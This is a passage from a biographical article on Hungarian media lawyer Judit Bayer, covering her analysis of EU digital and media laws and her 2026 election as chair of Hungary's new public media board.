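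A programme of this kind depends on its participants, and Twitter, by then under Elon Musk, left the voluntary code of practice on disinformation in 2023. Bayer thought this substantially weakened the part of the DSA that relies on such codes. She also criticises lawmakers for avoiding the basic constitutional question of how far a platform's right to arrange content extends. American and European law currently differ on this. The DMA requires fair and non-discriminatory ranking of products and services, which one could read as a demand for neutrality, but it does not define discrimination, and applying such a rule to political posts would raise the same constitutional question.

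The EMFA fits her theory of rights better than the DSA does. It gives the audience a right of access to a diversity of independent media content and obliges member states to create the conditions for it. Bayer sees this as a turning point because the EU had previously treated the media mainly as a market service. The form of the right also matches her argument, because it belongs to each individual but protects something people can only enjoy collectively.

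Enforcement is weaker. The EU included only subjects on which it could justify its power to legislate, and many provisions state principles and leave the details to member states. The regulation has no separate system of penalties, so the Commission has to use the ordinary infringement procedure if a state fails to comply. A legal challenge to the whole regulation was pending before the EU's Court of Justice when Bayer wrote her summary in 2025.

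The EMFA also gives national regulators much of the work, and Bayer warns that more needs to be done to make them independent in practice. Her wider argument for a state duty to improve the information environment therefore carries a risk. Such a duty is welcome where regulators are independent, but a government that already controls much of the media could use it as a pretext for more control. Bayer expects a dense network to provide protection, with regulators, the Commission, media companies and perhaps experts sharing power and watching one another. Its success depends on the regulators, which are its weakest part in the countries that most need protection.

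The AI Act is the least satisfactory of the three for Bayer. It sets stricter duties for riskier AI systems, so much depends on how it classifies them. She examined this question in *The place of content ranking algorithms on the AI risk spectrum* (2024), published in Telecommunications Policy. In the thesis summary a year later, she objected that many systems that shape public debate, including general content ranking, remain on the margins of the Act. A lawmaker who looks for serious and visible harm will easily overlook the harm from ranking if each decision causes very little.

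In *From Categorical to Contextual*, Luca Nannini argues that the Act's rules on high-risk systems, read together with the EU's definition of profiling, produce an all-or-nothing classification that may not suit the many ways recommendation systems influence people. Classifying all ranking systems as high-risk could therefore subject a system that recommends songs to the same rules as one that selects political news.

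The AI Act also has a reason to leave some of this to the DSA. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom (CMPF) in Florence explains that when a very large platform or search engine uses AI, the Act presumes that complying with the DSA's risk rules is enough, unless there are risks the DSA does not cover. This weakens Bayer's objection for the largest platforms, though not for smaller ones. But it also means that the AI Act leaves the problem of ranking to a law that, by her account, has no specific rule on it.

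### Reviews and the Academy doctorate

At least three journals published reviews of the 2024 book. Katsirea (2025), who had written one of the Parliament studies with Bayer, wrote the review in the Journal of Media Law, and Broughton Micova (2025) wrote the one in the Journal of Digital Media & Policy.

Shao (2026), in *Judit Bayer, Digital Media Regulation Within the European Union*, a review for the International Journal of Communication, called the book the first comprehensive scholarly synthesis of the EU's new laws on media and platforms. Shao praised the clear writing and the way Bayer combined legal analysis with communication theory, and considered the chapter on the EMFA the most detailed and critical. He found the section on microscopical rights "particularly sharp". He described its subject as how individual rights of expression add up to power for the platform, whereas Bayer emphasizes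 what the people who receive the information lose.

Shao had three criticisms, none of which he considered fatal. He thought that leaving out the data laws sometimes made the picture incomplete, that the analysis remained centred on Europe, and that Bayer was too optimistic about the EU as a political community, because rule-of-law problems in some member states could prevent uniform enforcement. The last criticism is the most important, since her remedy for cumulative harm relies on capable public authorities. She had become more cautious by 2025, when she wrote that the new laws would depend on the enforcing authorities' capacity, the Commission's actual influence, and geopolitical and economic forces outside the law.

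Bayer wrote this in the summary of her thesis for the title of Doctor of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences (DSc), the highest Hungarian research degree. The thesis covers mostly the same topics as the book, from the theory of media freedom to the EU's digital laws. The Academy admitted her application to the procedure on 26 June 2026. The thesis's repository entry, last changed on 30 June, does not record an award.

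## Chair of Hungary's public media board

In June 2026, the month the Academy admitted Bayer's application, the Hungarian parliament was rewriting the country's media law. The 12 April election had ended sixteen years of government by Viktor Orbán's Fidesz and its ally, the Christian Democrats (KDNP). The new governing party, Péter Magyar's Tisza, wanted to stop public media from broadcasting propaganda for any government. On 12 June three of its members introduced a bill to end the role of MTVA, the fund that ran the public channels, to separate the national news agency, MTI, and to create a new supervisory board. According to Portfolio's *Heteken belül megváltozhat Magyarország közmédiája* (2026), there was good reason to act, since the independence of public media was a long-standing problem and the EU also objected to the Hungarian rules.

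### Her criticism of the bill

Bayer published a detailed analysis of the bill on the news site Media1. Mandiner's *Figyelmeztet a médiajogász* (2026) reported that she thought the proposals could bring positive changes but objected to settling the most important questions without consulting the public and the media profession. The government planned a broader reform later, with wide consultation. Bayer doubted that parliament would then remake bodies whose members it had only just elected, so she thought parts of the hurried law would probably be permanent. The final vote was due on 22 or 23 June, less than two weeks after the bill was introduced.

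Some of the points in her article came from other experts in the industry. She had already criticised Hungarian media law under the previous government. In Index on Censorship's *Hungarian Parliament passes amendments to controversial media law* (2011), she argued that changes agreed with the European Commission did not completely remove the law's harmful effect.

The heads of the journalists' association and the press union separately criticised the 2026 bill, as did a media association close to Fidesz, according to Gondola's *Lapít a Telex* (2026). Gondola also reports a complaint, without attributing it to a particular critic, that party nominees would outnumber professional ones on the new board. The media lawyer Gábor Polyák, interviewed in Népszava's *Polyák Gábor* (2026), saw good intentions but thought the bill naive in places, because it gave another chance to two things that had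 not worked before. Serdült (2026), in *Papíron jól néz ki az új közmédia*, thought many details followed European practice but warned that some rules could be abused to undermine newsrooms' independence.

### Powers and membership

Parliament passed the law in June. The Independent Public Media Board (Független Közmédia Testület, FKT) exercises the owner's rights over Magyar Rádió és Televízió (MRTV), the company that succeeded MTVA and the broadcaster Duna. Its most important power so far has been choosing the company's chief executive.

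The board has nine seats. The government party nominates three members, the opposition parties nominate three, and media organisations propose candidates for the other three. Parliament votes on each nominee separately, and Diószegi-Horváth (2026) reported that election requires the support of two-thirds of its members. Party nominees serve for four years, or until a new parliament convenes if that is sooner, and the media organisations' nominees serve for two years.

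These rules favour the majority despite the equal number of party seats. A government party with two-thirds of the votes can elect its own nominees and reject everyone else's. The short terms also make the professional members, who are supposed to balance the parties, more dependent on parliament. Bayer's term runs from 9 September 2026 to September 2028, so unless there is an early election, the parliament that elected her will also decide on her successor.

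### From nomination to election

Twenty media organisations proposed fifteen people for the professional seats, according to Népszava's *Tizenöt jelöltből választhatják ki az MTVA új tulajdonosi testületének három szakmai tagját* (2026). The Médiakutató Foundation nominated Bayer. András Radetzky, deputy head of Hungarian Catholic Radio, had the most support, from three organisations. The Public Service Council chose from among the candidates. It dated from before the election and consisted of delegates from churches and civil organisations.

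The council did not admit four nominations and heard the remaining eleven candidates on 19 August. Its members and two delegates from the public media unions then voted by secret ballot, as Gondola's *A Független Közmédia Testület médiaszakmai jelöltjei* (2026) reported. Representatives of the nominating organisations could join the discussion but not vote. Bayer came first, followed by Miklós Sükösd, a sociologist and media researcher, and Árpád Kollár, a poet and literary organiser.

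Parliament's cultural committee was due to hear the three in the last week of August. Szily (2026) reported that it postponed the hearing at Tisza's request, after eight media organisations had intervened the night before. On 2 September the committee approved all three unanimously. Márk Radnai, the committee's Tisza deputy chair, then proposed Bayer as chair of the board. According to Népszava's *Újra elutasította a parlamenti bizottság a Fidesz-KDNP és a Mi Hazánk Mozgalom* (2026), everyone on the eleven-member committee agreed except István Szabadi of the far-right party Mi Hazánk, who abstained.

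On 8 September, the full parliament elected Bayer as a member by 140 votes to 45, with one abstention, and then as chair by 134 to 46, with six abstentions. The table shows how each member came to the board, including one whom parliament added in November.

| Member | Background | Nominated by | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judit Bayer | Media lawyer | Media organisations | 140 | 45 | 1 |
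| Miklós Sükösd | Sociologist | Media organisations | 140 | 45 | 1 |
| Árpád Kollár | Poet | Media organisations | 140 | 45 | 0 |
| Viktor Bálint | Economist, former publishing manager | Tisza | 135 | 51 | 0 |
| Miklós Hargitai | Journalist, head of the press union | Tisza | 134 | 52 | 0 |
| György Szabó | Former media executive | Tisza | 134 | 52 | 0 |
| Attila Koncz | Television professional | KDNP | 192 | 0 | 1 |

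Two-thirds of the 199 seats is 133, so Tisza's nominees passed by one or two votes. Bayer received slightly more, which suggests that a few members who rejected the government's choices accepted her. But most of the opposition's support for her in the committee did not carry over to the full parliament. No source explains why, but one possible reason is that the committee had refused the opposition's own nominees on the same day it approved her.

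Bayer was still an associate professor in Budapest in June, according to Gondola. No source says whether she kept her posts there and in Münster after her election.

### The dispute over independence

Professional bodies had objected to the council that chose Bayer. Kolozsi (2026), writing for the news site 444 in *Érdemi vezetői tapasztalat nélküli jelölteknek kellene őrködniük a közmédia felett*, counted twelve active members, four of them delegated by historic churches. Other delegating bodies included the Olympic committee, the rectors' conference and a county association for blind and partially sighted people. Hardly anyone on the council came from the media, yet it decided who would represent the profession. The professional bodies had asked beforehand for changes to the procedure, without success. Kolozsi disclosed that 444's publisher belonged to several of these organisations, so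 his account was not neutral.

He also objected that none of the three had managed a large organisation, although the board would act as owner of a company that spends tens of billions of forints a year. He accepted that Bayer and Sükösd were recognised experts, but mainly as academics.

The objection to the procedure is reasonable, but the result does not look like a favour to Fidesz, since the council put a long-standing critic of the party's media law first. The objection about experience is harder to answer for Bayer, whose known posts are in teaching and research. Tisza partly made up for both problems by nominating three people whom media organisations had already proposed, one of whom, Szabó, had been chief executive of the publisher Sanoma Media Budapest.

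The opposition seats caused a longer dispute. Fidesz nominated the broadcaster Beatrix Siklósi, the KDNP nominated the journalist Zoltán Martí, and Mi Hazánk nominated Zoltán Moys, who works in the media. The committee refused all three twice, so the board began with six members. According to Népszava, Radnai said in the debate on 8 September that Tisza could not accept anyone who had actively taken part in the propaganda of the past sixteen years, or whose attitude to human dignity and basic rights was questionable.

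Szily agreed with the refusals. He recalled that Catholic, Reformed, Lutheran and Jewish leaders had jointly protested against Siklósi's appointment to a senior editorial post in 2014. He described Moys as an organiser of neo-Nazi memorial hikes. He called the nominees an extremist package but gave no specific reason for including Martí.

Some critics of the law also thought the refusals were right. László Majtényi, a former head of Hungary's broadcasting regulator, told Czene (2026), in *Majtényi László*, that parliament had to reject unacceptable candidates, but that the law had made public media more dependent on party politics. Parliament can have good reasons to refuse a particular person, but when the majority judges every opposition nominee, the opposition holds its seats only with the majority's consent. A later government could use the same power to exclude people simply because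 they disagreed with it.

Bayer answered questions about this at a press conference on 14 October, covered in infoGyőr's *Bayer Judit* (2026). She regretted that the board had started incomplete, but said its work was legitimate and the law allowed it to make decisions with six members. The board had asked the opposition groups in writing for new nominees. She hoped for people with expertise and a commitment to public service who would not represent party interests and had no "stain" in their past involving violations of other people's rights or the rule of law. She added that if the opposition seats stayed empty, the law allowed parliament to fill them with others, such as professional members, and set no deadline.

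She also said that members, including Tisza's nominees, stop representing the party that nominated them once parliament elects them. This responds to the complaint that party nominees have a majority, but it describes how members should behave and cannot guarantee that they will. Her test for opposition candidates was also close to Radnai's. Unlike Radnai, she saw a positive reason to have them, because the parties would be respecting their own voters and public media should reflect opposition views as long as these stayed within the law.

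The opposition parties nominated new candidates. The committee rejected Fidesz's, the reporter Attila Császár, and Mi Hazánk's, the clinical psychologist Melinda Hal, each by seven votes to four. On 3 November parliament elected the KDNP's candidate, Attila Koncz, by 192 votes to none with one abstention, as Gondola's *OGY* (2026) reported. Koncz's election shows that Tisza was willing to accept an opposition nominee. But Fidesz, the largest of the former governing parties, still had no member, and two of the nine seats were empty when the board made its most important decision.

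### Choosing a chief executive

The board advertised the post of chief executive on 13 October, after holding a professional consultation, hearing international experts, and speaking to the heads of foreign public broadcasters and the European Broadcasting Union. Bayer said that experience in media management, especially in public media, would count in an applicant's favour, provided that their work there had been compatible with the media law and the public service code. This condition gave the board a reason to mark down managers from the Orbán years without excluding everyone who had worked in public media.

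She wanted public media to be colourful, modern and "affordable", to show the diversity of Hungarian society and to give space to every opinion. She argued, much as she had in her scholarship on media pluralism, that this would give democracy a broader social base. The interim management was due to present the results of an audit by the end of October, and she expected them to show how public media could run more economically. No source reports what the audit found. The board was also preparing a separate call for a head of MTI.

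Twenty-seven people had applied by the deadline of 12 November, and the board published their names. It considered 14 of the applications suitable and held hearings on 19 and 20 November, at which one applicant withdrew. It could not decide between the two strongest candidates, Attila Kert and Imre Szabó Stein, so it heard both again the next day and chose Kert by six votes to one.

Kert had been head of news at Hungarian Television, which dismissed him in 2010, and had run the Hungarian office of Euronews since 2013, according to *Kert Attila lett a közmédia új vezérigazgatója* (Molnár, 2026). Bayer explained that most of the board thought he had a better-grounded concept, more media management experience and a more secure financial plan. His appointment is open-ended, so he could remain in office long after Bayer's term ends. His basic salary is 2.9 million forints a month (about €7,900).

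The choice again raised the question of independence, because Kert had advised a working group linked to Tisza on public media. He said he had not been a member and had only given his opinion when asked. Bayer told Bicsérdi-Fülöp (2026), in *Kert Attila lesz a közmédia vezetője*, that the board found this answer completely reassuring. In her view, political involvement would have ruled out only an applicant who had worked with a party systematically and shared its interests.

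This rule is workable, since banning anyone who had ever advised a party would exclude many people who know the field. But the line between occasional advice and cooperation is imprecise, and the board had to draw it for a candidate who had helped people close to the party that elected most of the board's members. Journalists asked about a political deal when Bayer handed Kert a draft contract on 23 November, but none of the reports contains evidence of one.

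Parliament also has influence through the budget. The board can choose who makes decisions about staff and programming, but it does not control how much money they have. Parliament has set aside 80 billion forints (about €217 million) for public media in 2027, down 43 percent from 141 billion in 2026. Kert said he might have to dismiss 500 employees. He also wanted to spend less on sports broadcasts, start a new news site and streaming service, and investigate public television's war propaganda. In an interview reported in *Kert Attila* (Mészáros, 2026), he said that people who had spread party or Russian propaganda could not stay.

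In October, Bayer said that the new chief executive could start as early as the day after the election, but this is taking longer. On 3 December, Kert named three members of his team: Krisztina Bombera, Balázs Lévai and Iván Nagy. According to Szántó (2026), in *Kert Attila megnevezte közmédiás csapatának három tagját*, he will formally join MRTV in late December and begin substantive work on 4 January 2027.
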